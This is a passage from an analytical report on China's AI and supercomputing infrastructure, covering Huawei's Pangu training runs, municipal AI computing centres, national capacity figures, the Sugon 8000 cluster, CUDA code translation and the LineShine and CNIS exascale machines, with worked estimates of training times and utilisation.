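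PanGu-Σ uses a fixed, random table instead of a learned router to assign each token to one expert within its domain, such as Chinese text or program code. This spreads the work fairly evenly and keeps All-to-All traffic within each domain. The model started from PanGu-α's weights and processed another 329 billion tokens in about 100 days. The average speed was about half the highest reported speed of 69,905 tokens per second, at which the training would have taken 54 days. The Chinese part of the model did better than earlier Chinese models across 16 tests.

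By 2025 the clusters were much larger. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, describes a model with 718 billion parameters that ran on about 6,000 Ascend chips at a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 30.0%. The team's first attempt, on about 4,000 chips, had reached 18.9%. Most of the improvement came from better communication and memory use:

- The software separates All-to-All traffic inside a server from traffic between servers, and overlaps both with computation.
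- It recomputes only selected activations and moves others temporarily to the host's memory.
- It predicts which experts will be busy and moves them between chips to even out the load.

The team also designed the model around the chip, which has high arithmetic throughput but comparatively little bandwidth. It simulated about 10,000 combinations of layer count, width and number of experts, and picked one that suited the chip. Lu and colleagues didn't have this option when they ran existing Llama designs on Tianhe.

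| Model | Parameters | Chips | Highest reported speed | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (2021) | 207 billion, dense | 2,048, later 1,024 | Not stated | Cloud Brain II, a state machine |
| PanGu-Σ (2023) | 1.085 trillion, mixture of experts | 512 | 69,905 tokens per second | Ascend cluster, no state centre named |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | 718 billion, mixture of experts | About 6,000 | 1.46 million tokens per second | Huawei's own clusters |

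At 1.46 million tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens takes about eight days. The Pangu Team reports that the finished model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. The MFU of 30% is close to the 35% that the Tsinghua group later reached with BaGuaLu-2 on GPUs. Ascend clusters can clearly train large, useful models, but only PanGu-α is good evidence of what a state centre has done with them.

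### Wuhan builds a "power plant"

Wuhan started building its AI Computing Center in January 2021 and opened it at the end of May. Synced's *Huawei's AI Computing Center in Wuhan Begins Operation* (2021) gives its initial capacity as 100 PFLOPS. The city government initiated the project and left its construction to the East Lake High-tech Development Zone, according to China Daily's *Phase-two of Wuhan AI center begins operation* (2022). Huawei supplied the Ascend chips and much of the technical support. The second phase doubled the capacity in February 2022, and another expansion brought it to 400 PFLOPS in September 2024.

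The Wuhan centre had about 40 users within months of opening, and their demand already exceeded 200 PFLOPS, according to China Daily's *Wuhan AI Computing Center leads China's computing development* (2021). Its staff wanted computing to become a public resource like water, electricity and gas. Chen Bin, the operation manager, compared such centres to power plants in China Services Info's *Wuhan computing centers serve industries* (2023). One customer, a small technology company, said buying computing time had cut its costs and shortened its development work.

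Other places used different arrangements. In Fuzhou, the state-owned Fuzhou Electronics & Information Group built a centre with 105 PFLOPS in its first phase and 400 planned (Yuan, *Southeastern China's Fujian Province launches AI computing center*). Huawei helped Tianjin build a centre with a planned 300 PFLOPS, which opened with 58 users under contract (Li, *Huawei helps build a new AI computing center*). A subsidiary of the provincial broadcaster is the main investor and operator of another project in Wuhan, worth 2.5 billion yuan (Yicai Global, *Hubei Radio & TV soars after joining USD345 million AI computing project*). A district of Xiamen worked with the state telecoms company China Mobile. By mid-2025, more than 30 cities were building AI centres, according to the consultancy Sinolytics.

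Local governments and state-owned companies usually paid, or at least carried much of the risk, while a technology company supplied the machines. This arrangement gave Huawei buyers for its chips and developers who had to learn its software.

### Counting in P

Operators state capacity in "P" (PFLOPS), normally meaning peak speed in 16-bit formats. At 256 TFLOPS per chip, Wuhan's original 100 P would take about 390 Ascend 910s, or roughly 50 servers. TaihuLight's peak of 125 PFLOPS is for FP64, so it is not directly comparable.

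A 100-petaflop centre could train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in about 12 days at 40% utilisation. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would take eight months. Most of the early municipal centres were therefore too small to train a leading language model, even if they ran nothing else.

Press reports have confused the units of computing capacity. China Daily gave Wuhan's capacity in "petahash", a unit from Bitcoin mining. Yicai Global put the broadcaster's project at 25,000 FLOPS, far below the capacity of any phone. TechNode's *China Mobile signs 155 million yuan deal for its compute platform* (2026) reports that a single Guangdong contract, worth about $22 million, would supply 160 EFLOPS with Huawei's newer Ascend 910C cards. Each card would then cost only about 1,000 yuan, so the real figure is probably around 160 PFLOPS.

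Even with correct units, the price of one PFLOPS depends on what comes with it. A 2026 tender from Guangxi's regional information centre includes one lot for at least 354 PFLOPS in FP16 with a budget of 41.9 million yuan, or about 118,000 yuan per PFLOPS. Another lot is for only 35 PFLOPS but more storage, at about 435,000 yuan per PFLOPS.

### Two centres side by side

Wuhan has an AI computing centre and a supercomputing centre on the same road, which makes it a good place to compare the two. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes both.

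| | Wuhan AI Computing Center | Wuhan Supercomputing Center |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | May 2021 | November 2022 |
| Hardware suited to | 16-bit matrix arithmetic on Ascend chips | Simulation and data-heavy scientific work |
| Main users | About 300 companies by September 2024, plus universities | Aerospace, genome sequencing and defence; over 100 enterprises |
| Pricing | Sells computing time, including to small firms | Also serves paying firms; joined the AI centre's 2023 incentive plan |
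| Mandate | Help local industry to adopt AI | Support research and high-tech fields |

In November 2024 the supercomputing centre came first in one category and second in another on Graph500, a ranking based on searching huge networks of linked data. These searches depend on memory and communication, so the large matrix units of an AI accelerator would help little.

The division isn't strict. The genomics institute BGI-Research uses both centres. Huawei's *Wuhan Supercomputing Center* lists climate modelling and industrial simulation among the pair's joint work, and both fields increasingly use neural networks. China Daily's *Wuhan issues large AI model incentive plan* (2023) reports that the two centres issued a joint plan that year to encourage local companies and universities to build large models.

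The AI centre's main model is Zidong Taichu, which handles text, images and other data. Huawei developed it with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and a local research institute. Hannas and colleagues report that the centre hosts the model and that version 3.0 is claimed to have 100 billion parameters. They describe the two centres as supporting the training of frontier models, but give no chip count, token count or utilisation for any training run, so the evidence is thin compared with that for PanGu-α.

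### From pilot zones to a national network

National policy at first encouraged cities to build AI computing centres. In September 2020 the government approved Wuhan as a pilot zone for AI development, and the city's computing centre became one of the zone's main projects. Gao's slides also link Cloud Brain II to the major science facilities that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, supported under the 2021–2025 five-year plan.

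Officials already counted AI hardware separately from other computers. A Chinese white paper with data for 2020, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put "intelligent computing power" at over 40% of the national total. The "east data, west compute" programme then steered new data centres towards western regions with cheap land and energy. Later, the industry ministry's notice on the *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* listed 22 data-centre technologies on which the ministry wanted progress by 2026 and offered companies and institutes subsidies to develop them.

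In April 2026 the leadership made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipelines and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The ministry followed in September with a plan for the years to 2030.

The official totals are in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026):

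| Date | National "intelligent computing" capacity |
|---|---|
| June 2025 (calculated from the growth rate) | About 789 EFLOPS |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 EFLOPS |

Sinolytics gives 788 EFLOPS for mid-2025 and labels it FP16, so the official figures are almost certainly 16-bit peak speeds too. It also cited a projection of 2,782 EFLOPS for 2028, and China had reached nearly four fifths of that two years early. Capacity has to grow by about 40% a year to meet the 2030 target, compared with 177% in the past year.

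The municipal centres account for very little of these national totals. Wuhan's 400 PFLOPS is about 0.02% of the June 2026 figure. Beijing's public AI platform passed 10,000 PFLOPS in March 2025, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025), but that is still under half a percent of the June 2026 figure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a single Huawei campus had the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s in November 2026. That is roughly 80 EFLOPS, or 200 times the Wuhan centre's capacity.

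### Buying Chinese chips

State-backed centres must use Chinese chips, according to Sinolytics, and those that do can get subsidies covering up to half their power bills. DigiTimes reported in March 2026 that China was also gradually limiting Intel and AMD CPUs in government-funded systems, which helps Chinese suppliers such as Loongson and Phytium.

A tender from the Longgang District government in Shenzhen specifies AI servers with four domestic 48-core Arm processors and eight AI chips, each with at least 64 GB of HBM and 280 TFLOPS in FP16. These requirements closely match Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend products, and Cloud Brain II has the same layout of four processors and eight accelerators. Under the tender's warranty terms, if a trade dispute or export controls make spare parts unobtainable, the two sides will negotiate instead of holding the supplier to the repair deadline. China Mobile's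 Guangdong contract excludes imported equipment altogether.

Not every local centre started out this way. Wuhan's Wuchang district opened one with the company Inspur Cloud in March 2024, and Hubei Daily described its accelerators only as "globally leading", which may well mean they were made by Nvidia.

The rules guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market, but they make a centre dependent on what those companies can deliver, and US controls limit how many chips Huawei can have made. DigiTimes counts Huawei's Ascend among the few Chinese platforms with documented use in training large models. A city that buys from a lesser-known supplier may satisfy the rules but get hardware that few customers have software for.

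### Idle centres and booked clusters

In March 2025 MIT Technology Review published an investigation by Caiwei Chen into China's data centre boom. Chen spoke to contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company. According to AIwire's summary, *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), many new facilities stood empty, and Chinese news outlets had reported that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused.

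The 80% figure is an upper limit that Chen took from other outlets, and it covers private as well as state-funded centres, so it can't be used as a utilisation rate for the municipal ones. The explanation for it is convincing, though. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, which draws on the same investigation, the property slump after the pandemic increased the pressure to find new sources of growth. Government and private investors then built hundreds of data centres in 2023 and 2024. By the time many of them were ready, GPU rental prices had collapsed and their designs were out of date.

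Local figures vary widely. In December 2024 the Wuchang centre had installed 22 of its planned 100 PFLOPS and had a little over ten customers. Another centre in the same city, owned by the state-owned company China Electronics Cloud, had also planned 100 PFLOPS, and its manager told Huanqiu in June 2025 that nearly all of it was in use. That centre also had only about ten customers, but they included developers of large models, who use far more computing power than an ordinary local firm.

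Small centres are also hard to combine. If five cities with 100 PFLOPS each trained a 70-billion-parameter dense model together, using data parallelism and batches of four million tokens, the computation would take about 8 seconds per step at 40% utilisation. Each city would then have to send 224 GB of gradients in a ring All-Reduce, which would take 18 seconds over a dedicated 100-gigabit-per-second line. The chips would be idle most of the time unless the developers changed the training method to exchange gradients less often. Connecting the centres works much better for jobs that fit into one of them, because a scheduler can send each job to a centre with room.

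The government has mostly responded by connecting computing centres and making their capacity easier to use. By mid-2026 it had approved 17 regional nodes for linking computing resources, and the ministry announced that it could now monitor capacity nationwide. He Baohong, chief engineer of a research academy under the ministry, said policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether companies could find and use them. The government is trying out "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small firms, and the National Supercomputing Internet offers a common marketplace for capacity from many centres.

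Local governments also subsidise demand. Xiamen covers up to 60% of a company's computing costs, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026), and a new centre in Zhengzhou has reportedly given local firms free vouchers (Sixth Tone). Wuchang gave 44 companies over 15 million yuan in Huawei cloud vouchers in three years, and the companies added more than 10 million yuan of their own. Such schemes fill idle machines, but they make it harder to tell how much customers would buy at full price.

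Linking centres can also inflate capacity statistics. The Xiamen district's centre reports more than 2,200 PFLOPS from "self-built and integrated resources", some of which may belong to other operators, who could also be counting them.

Demand was much stronger in 2026, at least for large clusters. In March, Shenzhen opened a cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910C cards with 11,000 PFLOPS, according to Digital Today. Customers had fully booked the 3,000-PFLOPS first stage and had reserved 92% of the capacity when the second stage started. DigiTimes called the project a test of whether China can build a usable training base rather than one with only high nominal capacity. By August, The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) was describing a worldwide shortage of computing power, and China was on course to nearly double its data centre capacity within five years.

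A booking rate can overstate utilisation, since customers can reserve cards and leave them idle or run them inefficiently. The ministry has published no national figure for how much of the 2,185 EFLOPS is used, and its chief engineer still named better utilisation as a priority in September 2026. By the occupancy rate that Epoch AI uses, about a quarter of the racks were empty even in Horinger, the Inner Mongolian district where Huawei has its large campus. The small centres of 2021 to 2024 have probably gained least from the new demand. A few hundred older Ascend chips can run finished models or adapt small ones, but a developer who needs 6,000 chips for one training run has to go elsewhere.

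## The National Supercomputing Internet and Sugon's large clusters

China is recombining supercomputing and AI computing at the national level, though Wuhan runs separate centres for them. The National Supercomputing Internet offers time on both kinds of centre through one online platform, and its largest machine, the Sugon 8000, runs simulations and AI training on the same chips.

### A marketplace for computing time

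Central government ministries started the National Supercomputing Internet, which opened in April 2024, according to the People's Daily (人民日报) article *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026). It is a booking and scheduling service for many machines. By October 2026 it connected more than 30 centres in 14 provinces, with 3.5 million processor cores and 250,000 accelerator cards, according to China Science Daily's *国家超算互联网十大前沿应用在深发布* (2026). It had almost 1.8 million registered users, up from 1.4 million in July.

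The platform has adapted more than 1,900 open models to its hardware. New users get a free package of 200 card-hours (a card-hour is one accelerator for one hour), 500 GB of storage and 10 million tokens for using ready-made models. The card-hours would run eight cards for 25 hours, enough to test a program or adapt a small model. Training the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on a trillion tokens would take about 760 packages, assuming 40% utilisation on an accelerator like the Hygon K100 described below.

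The platform's core node, in Zhengzhou, Henan province, came online on 8 July 2026 and handles operations, scheduling and matching customers with capacity, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026). Sugon, the server maker behind the third line of Chinese supercomputers, built the node's main cluster and plays a large part in running the service. At a conference in October, the head of Sugon's computing-services company spoke about the platform's ten leading applications.

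Chik reports in the South China Morning Post, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, that the node grew from 30,000 to 60,000 cards in the two months to April. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) describes the cluster as dedicated to "AI for science", the use of AI models in scientific research. By July the node could reportedly offer more than 100,000 cards.

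### Are there really 100,000 cards?

On 10 July Sugon declared the Sugon 8000 complete and connected to the platform. The reports from that day are effectively a single source. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026) has almost the same wording as a commercial notice, *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (今日热点网, 2026), and the state news agency Xinhua attributes its story, *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成* (毛 and 梁, 2026), to Sugon.

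The published card counts refer to different things:

| Number of cards | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | Cards in operation at the core node in April 2026 |
| More than 100,000 | What the node can offer, and the size of the Sugon 8000, as announced in July |
| More than 110,000 | The most that one section of Sugon's network can connect |
| 40,000 to 90,000 | Cards used in most of the large runs that Sugon presented in October |

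In October, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) described the system only as "capable of supporting" over 100,000 cards. But a run on 90,000 cards requires that many installed cards, so if the October figures are right, nearly all of the cluster exists. Wang and Ma also report that more than 20 applications run on the full system, which would show that the whole cluster exists, but they don't give a card count for any of them.

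These figures all come from Sugon or state media. The consultancy Sinolytics looked at the large Chinese systems shown at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July and concluded that only a few vendors had deployed theirs commercially at scale and many of the systems were still prototypes.

人民日报 reports that the cluster was fully loaded in its first week, with more than 150,000 jobs a day. If all 100,000 cards were busy around the clock, the average job used at most 16 card-hours. A training run on 10,000 cards uses that much in six seconds. The Sugon 8000 therefore mostly served many small users that week, as a national supercomputing centre does.

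### The Hygon accelerator

The July announcement names Hygon as a supplier of the cluster's chips but doesn't specify the accelerator model. Hygon, which like Sugon is under US sanctions, makes general-purpose processors and accelerators called DCUs. 东吴证券 (2026), a Chinese broker, describes the DCU as a GPU-type design with a programming environment similar to Nvidia's CUDA. The third generation went on sale in 2025, and a fourth is in development. According to the broker, even the first generation came close to Nvidia's A100.

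Sugon lists the precisions that the cluster supports, but not its speed at each. The only detailed figures are for an older card, the K100, from an unofficial specification page, evokernel-specs' *海光 DCU K100*:

| Format | Sugon 8000, as announced | Hygon K100 |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | Supported, no speed given | Not listed |
| FP32 | Supported, no speed given | Not listed |
| BF16 | Supported, no speed given | 192 TFLOPS |
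| FP8 | Not specified | Not supported |
| INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) | Supported, no speed given | 384 trillion operations per second |

The K100 has 96 GB of HBM and reads it at 2,400 GB per second, so a program must perform 80 BF16 operations per byte read to use the chip's full computing speed. The figure is 180 for the SW26010-Pro and about 540 for the Tianhe line's MT-3000. If the Sugon 8000's card is at all similar to the K100, it avoids the slow memory that held back language models on the older supercomputers.

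The scaleX, a cluster that Sugon showed in December 2025, offers a second clue. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* reports over 5 EFLOPS from 10,240 cards, or about 490 TFLOPS per card, but doesn't state the precision. The figure could be a newer chip's 16-bit speed, or it could be an 8-bit speed, which would be roughly double the 16-bit speed of the same hardware.

With 100,000 cards, these two figures give a peak of 19 or 49 EFLOPS. The lower peak is 3.6 times the 16-bit peak of the 96,000 Sunway nodes that BaGuaLu used. Either peak would be about 1% to 2% of China's official "intelligent computing" capacity.

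Sugon's engineers stress that the machine runs simulation and AI on the same accelerators. In IT168's *从“算得快”到“算得准又用得上”* (2026), chief engineer Bu Jingde says that every accelerator supports FP64, FP32 and BF16, and that over 40% of the cluster's applications combine simulation with AI. These applications can switch between the two without moving their data. However, FP64 circuits take up chip area and don't help train language models, so a pure AI accelerator made with the same process could be faster at 16 bits. This matters more in China, where US controls limit access to the most advanced chipmaking.

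### The network and the cooling

Sugon's own network, scaleFabric, works much like InfiniBand, which is common in supercomputers and AI clusters. It lets one computer read or write another's memory without interrupting the other's processor. Each link carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, and a message takes as little as 0.9 microseconds, according to China Securities Journal's *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (2026). The link's bandwidth is twice that of a node's link on the New Generation Sunway.

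Keeping so many cards working at once is another problem. If each card failed once in ten years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one every 53 minutes, and a run that used them all would have to return to its last checkpoint each time. Li Bin, a senior vice-president at Sugon, said circuit boards for the cluster had to be ten times as reliable as those in ordinary equipment. The computers sit in a liquid that boils at about 50°C and carries the heat away as vapour. Li said the steady temperature helps reliability. The cooling also saves power. By Sugon's figures, everything apart from the computers adds 4% to the site's electricity use.

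### Ten applications, mostly scientific

In October Sugon presented ten applications of the cluster, chosen from 15 fields. China Science Daily's *国之重器！它“大尺度”支撑起十大世界级科研应用* (2026) goes through them one by one. They include:

- a simulation of the universe with about 4 trillion particles of dark matter;
- a simulation of a rocket's exhaust on a grid of 6.77 trillion cells;
- a ten-day global weather forecast with 5-kilometre spacing that takes less than an hour;
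- an ocean forecast with one-kilometre spacing;
- a model of the human brain from Fudan University;
- a platform for breeding maize.

None of the ten is a language model, though several use neural networks. In one, a network predicts the forces between atoms almost as accurately as a quantum-mechanical calculation, but with far less computation. The engineers increased this simulation from 40 billion atoms to 3.6 trillion. As with the reactor-steel program on Sunway and Tianhe, researchers train such a network before the simulation, so the size of the run is weak evidence about training.

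Some of the numbers vary between accounts. The two China Science Daily articles, published a day apart, describe the weather forecast as "5-kilometre" and as "kilometre-scale". Sugon says the brain model has 100 billion neurons, but IT168 points out that Fudan's own figure is 86 billion.

Several applications kept over 90% of their efficiency on 10,000 or more cards, but these results are for weak scaling, in which the problem grows with the machine. An astronomer with ten times as many cards can simulate ten times as many particles, but limits on batch size keep a language-model developer from scaling up the same way.

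In November, a calculation on the Sugon 8000 won the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award in high-performance computing, at the SC26 supercomputing conference in the United States, according to 第一财经's *问鼎戈登·贝尔奖 曙光8000实现超算应用新突破* (2026). This is the best outside evidence that the machine works. The University of Science and Technology of China and its partners used a neural network to calculate the quantum state of the iron-molybdenum cofactor, the part of an enzyme where bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Earlier teams had used the same general approach on the New Generation Sunway. The approach involves training a network, but only for one molecule. A global weather simulation with 1.5-kilometre spacing, also run on the Sugon 8000, was a finalist for the Gordon Bell climate prize.

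### Language models on 10,000 cards

Global Times' *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (2026) lists language-model training among the cluster's uses. Li told China Securities Journal that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards, and that even a developer who got all of them would struggle to gain much speed. He said Sugon would need to work with model developers on their algorithms.

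A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters in batches of 16 million tokens. Each copy of the model occupies 25 cards, and each card has the K100's speed, runs at 40% utilisation and can send 50 GB per second.

| | 10,000 cards | 100,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 400 | 4,000 |
| Tokens per copy in each step | 40,000 | 4,000 |
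| Computation per step | 8.8 s | 0.88 s |
| Gradient exchange per step | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

With ten times as many cards, the computation takes a tenth of the time but the gradient exchange takes as long as before, so the exchange grows from under 3% of the computing time to about a quarter. Each copy of the model also gets only about one text of 4,000 tokens per batch, so if its 25 cards form a pipeline, most of them will be idle at any moment. A batch ten times as large would fix both problems, but a training run on two trillion tokens would then update the weights only 12,500 times.

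Li also said leading Chinese AI companies had completed full pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text, on the cluster with around 10,000 cards. The models included a language model and a "world model", which learns to predict how an environment changes. At the speed in the table, 10,000 cards could train the 70-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens in about 13 days, so the hardware is fast enough for such a run. Li's interview appeared on 14 July, four days after Sugon declared the cluster complete, so these runs probably used the cards installed earlier in the year.

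If Li is right, this goes well beyond any published language-model training on the Sunway or Tianhe machines. But he named no company or model and gave no token count or utilisation, and the claim comes from the company that sells the hardware. It would be much more credible if one of the developers confirmed it in a technical report, as Huawei's Pangu team did for its Ascend clusters.

The cluster also runs trained models. Sugon offers more than 400 of them online, and Li estimated that the whole cluster could handle 5% to 10% of the tokens that China's AI services process.

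### Moving CUDA code to Chinese chips

Most scientific software for accelerators uses CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. CUDA includes a programming language, a compiler and many tuned libraries, and programmers have written code for it for almost two decades. Wang Yangang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls it "a deep moat that is very hard to cross" in China Daily's *China unveils software platform to boost use of homegrown supercomputing chips* (2026).

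Wang led the development of Yisuanfangzhou, a software platform that several research institutes and Sugon released on 29 June 2026. It has a library of 16 tuned solvers for common scientific problems, an assistant that sets up fluid simulations from plain-language instructions, and BoundX, an AI tool that translates CUDA code. The developers plan to connect the platform to the National Supercomputing Internet.

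Users upload pieces of a program to BoundX. The tool analyses their logic, rewrites them for a Chinese chip, sets up the software they need, and compiles and runs the result, according to Science and Technology Daily's *破解软件迁移难题* (2026). Wang says code that took an engineer about ten hours to convert now takes half an hour. The developers report that 71% of automatic conversions succeed, over 20 percentage points more than with other leading Chinese tools.

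Engineers must still convert the other 29%. If each failure took an engineer the full ten hours, the average would be about 3.4 hours, or a third of the old time rather than a twentieth. The success rate may be lower for large programs. If the 71% applies to single pieces of code, a program with ten independent pieces would convert without manual work only about 3% of the time.

The 71% figure comes without a public definition of success or a measure of the translated code's speed. Both matter because a translated program may compile and run but give slightly wrong answers, or give the right answers slowly because the original programmer tuned it for the memory and core layout of an Nvidia chip.

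*CASS*, a 2025 paper on translating Nvidia code for AMD's chips, reports that its language models reached 95% accuracy on source code but only 37.5% on assembly code. AMD's source language closely resembles CUDA, while assembly code is close to the machine's own instructions. These results aren't directly comparable with BoundX's because the chips and tests differ. Hygon's CUDA-like environment should make source code relatively easy to translate, but some of the fastest AI code includes low-level instructions specific to Nvidia.

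Unlike scientists, language-model developers mostly write in PyTorch, so they can avoid most of the translation if the chipmaker supports PyTorch well. The speed of their models depends on a fairly small set of operations, such as attention and the exchange of tokens between experts, which engineers usually have to tune by hand for each new chip. An automatic translator would have saved the BaGuaLu team little of this tuning on Sunway.

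China Science Daily reports that many Chinese research teams worry most about having to rewrite their code for a domestic platform, and that users of the National Supercomputing Internet don't have to. This is true for the nearly one thousand applications that Sugon's engineers and their partners have already adapted. Cao Zhennan, a vice-president at Sugon, said "We can't say it's solved" when IT168 asked him whether China had solved the problem of making its own hardware.

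## Training on the exascale machines of 2026, LineShine and CNIS

LineShine, the exascale machine at the Shenzhen supercomputing centre, has no accelerator cards, unlike Sugon's cluster. Its general-purpose processors contain the kind of matrix hardware usually found on such cards. In *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same neural network on LineShine and on the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which uses accelerators. Their results allow a fairly direct comparison of the two designs.

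### LineShine

The Shenzhen centre, which is on the US Entity List, began developing LineShine's hardware in 2023 with the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center company and other partners, according to Dongarra. Sun Yat-sen University says it led the project, in *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*. The centre unveiled the machine in April 2026, according to *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026).

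In June LineShine became the first Chinese machine since 2017 to lead the TOP500 list. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) reports that it sustained 2.198 EFLOPS in FP64, 80% of its peak, while drawing 42.2 MW. It also came first on the data-heavy HPCG benchmark, with 22 PFLOPS, 0.8% of its peak.

*CerebroSim* (2026) reports that LineShine has 22,680 nodes, each with two LX2 processors. At Dongarra's figure of 482.4 TFLOPS per node, the FP16 peak is 10.9 EFLOPS, about twice that of the 96,000 Sunway nodes that BaGuaLu used. LineShine's HPL-MxP result of 7.92 EFLOPS is 72% of this peak. The AI papers describe 20,480 nodes as the full machine, which lowers the FP16 peak to 9.9 EFLOPS.

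Each node can send 200 GB per second, eight times as much as a node of the New Generation Sunway. Dongarra puts the bandwidth between the two halves of the machine at 3.5 petabits per second at least. That minimum is about a fifth of what half the nodes could send at full speed, so programmers still have reason to keep heavy traffic among nearby nodes.

### The LX2 processor

An LX2 has 304 Arm cores on two dies (pieces of silicon), and each die has four clusters of 38 cores. Each cluster is built with 40 cores, but two are switched off, presumably so that the maker can use dies with small defects.

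The processor has two kinds of memory. The faster is 32 GB in the processor package and has a bandwidth of about 4 TB per second. Most sources call it HBM, but Cozma suspects it is a Chinese design that differs from conventional HBM. The slower is 256 GB of DDR5, the usual memory in servers.

Cores can read the fast memory at full speed only from their own cluster's share. In *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured 450 GB per second when a cluster read its own 4 GB share, 230 GB per second when it read another cluster's share on the same die, and 45 GB per second when it read from the node's other processor. Both AI teams therefore ran one process per cluster, or 16 per node, whereas the BaGuaLu team ran one per node.

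A model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB for weights, gradients and optimiser state. A node has only 64 GB of HBM, so most of this data has to stay in DDR5, which each die reads at about 125 GB per second. To keep the processor busy from DDR5 alone, a program would have to do almost 1,000 FP16 operations per byte, compared with 60 from HBM. Each die has a copying engine that can move data between the two memories while the cores compute.

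Nobody has officially named the LX2's maker. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the TOP500 list* reports that Jon Peddie Research called it "Huawei's LX2". The software Zhou and colleagues used on LineShine also suggests Huawei is the maker, because it includes KML, Huawei's mathematics library for its own Arm processors. Neither clue shows which factory made the chip.

### How an outer-product unit speeds up training

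The LX2's cores support Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension, a set of instructions based on outer products. The outer product of two lists is a table of every number in the first list multiplied by every number in the second. A program can multiply two matrices by adding up such tables.

Suppose the first matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 0), and the second has the rows (4, 5) and (6, 7):

1. The first column of the first matrix is (2, 3), and the first row of the second is (4, 5). Their outer product has the rows (8, 10) and (12, 15).
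2. The second column is (1, 0) and the second row is (6, 7). Their outer product has the rows (6, 7) and (0, 0).
3. The sum of the two tables has the rows (14, 17) and (12, 15), which is the product of the matrices.

In FP64, the LX2's matrix unit takes two lists of eight numbers and does 64 multiplications and 64 additions with one instruction, keeping the running totals in a special register inside the core. An ordinary vector instruction multiplies the same lists pair by pair and gets only eight products. *Matrix-PIC* (2026) reports that the matrix unit's peak is about four times the vector peak. The gain is probably four rather than eight because a core can start two vector instructions at once. At 1.55 GHz, 304 cores each doing 128 operations per clock cycle reach the processor's FP64 peak of 60.3 TFLOPS.

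Matrix units are well suited to training because matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the arithmetic of a large language model. They don't speed up the optimiser update, though.

Small matrices leave much of the unit unused. In FP32 it works on 16-by-16 tables, so a 5-by-5 matrix fills only 25 of the 256 places. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in an earthquake simulation, described in *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU*. They packed several small matrices into one instruction and made better use of memory, which made the whole program four to six times as fast. A language model's matrices are usually thousands of numbers wide, so they fill the unit.

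### CNIS and its probable builder

CNIS has 5,632 nodes, each with two 64-core processors and eight accelerators. It has almost exactly as many accelerators as LineShine has processors, so the two chips are easy to compare:

| | LX2 (LineShine) | CNIS accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the machine | 45,360 | 45,056 |
| FP64 peak | 60.3 TFLOPS | 32.7 TFLOPS |
| FP32 peak | 120.6 TFLOPS | 65.5 TFLOPS |
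| FP16 peak | 241 TFLOPS | 470 TFLOPS |
| Fast memory | 32 GB at 4 TB/s | 64 GB at 1.8 TB/s |
| FP16 operations per byte needed to stay busy | 60 | 261 |
| FP16 peak of the whole machine | 10.9 EFLOPS | 21.2 EFLOPS |

CNIS is slower than LineShine in the number formats used for simulation but twice as fast in the format used for language models. Each CNIS node has the same network bandwidth as a LineShine node, 200 GB per second, but almost eight times the FP16 speed, so communication between nodes could slow 16-bit training much more on CNIS than on LineShine.

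Zhou and colleagues don't name the builder of CNIS, but the hardware strongly suggests Sugon, with chips from Hygon:

- The description of the host processors fits the x86 design of Intel and AMD, which Hygon also uses.
- The accelerators run software compatible with ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, as Hygon's do.
- The network resembles InfiniBand and has 400-gigabit links, like Sugon's scaleFabric.
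- One co-author, Jingde Bu, has the same name as Sugon's chief engineer, though the paper lists him as an independent researcher.

The accelerator's 470 TFLOPS is also close to the 490 TFLOPS per card that Sugon announced, without stating the precision, for its scaleX cluster. If the Sugon 8000 uses the same accelerator, 100,000 cards would have an FP16 peak of about 47 EFLOPS, near the higher of the two estimates in the previous section. CNIS could be an early stage of that cluster, which was still growing in April 2026. No source confirms either connection.

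### A model of atomic forces

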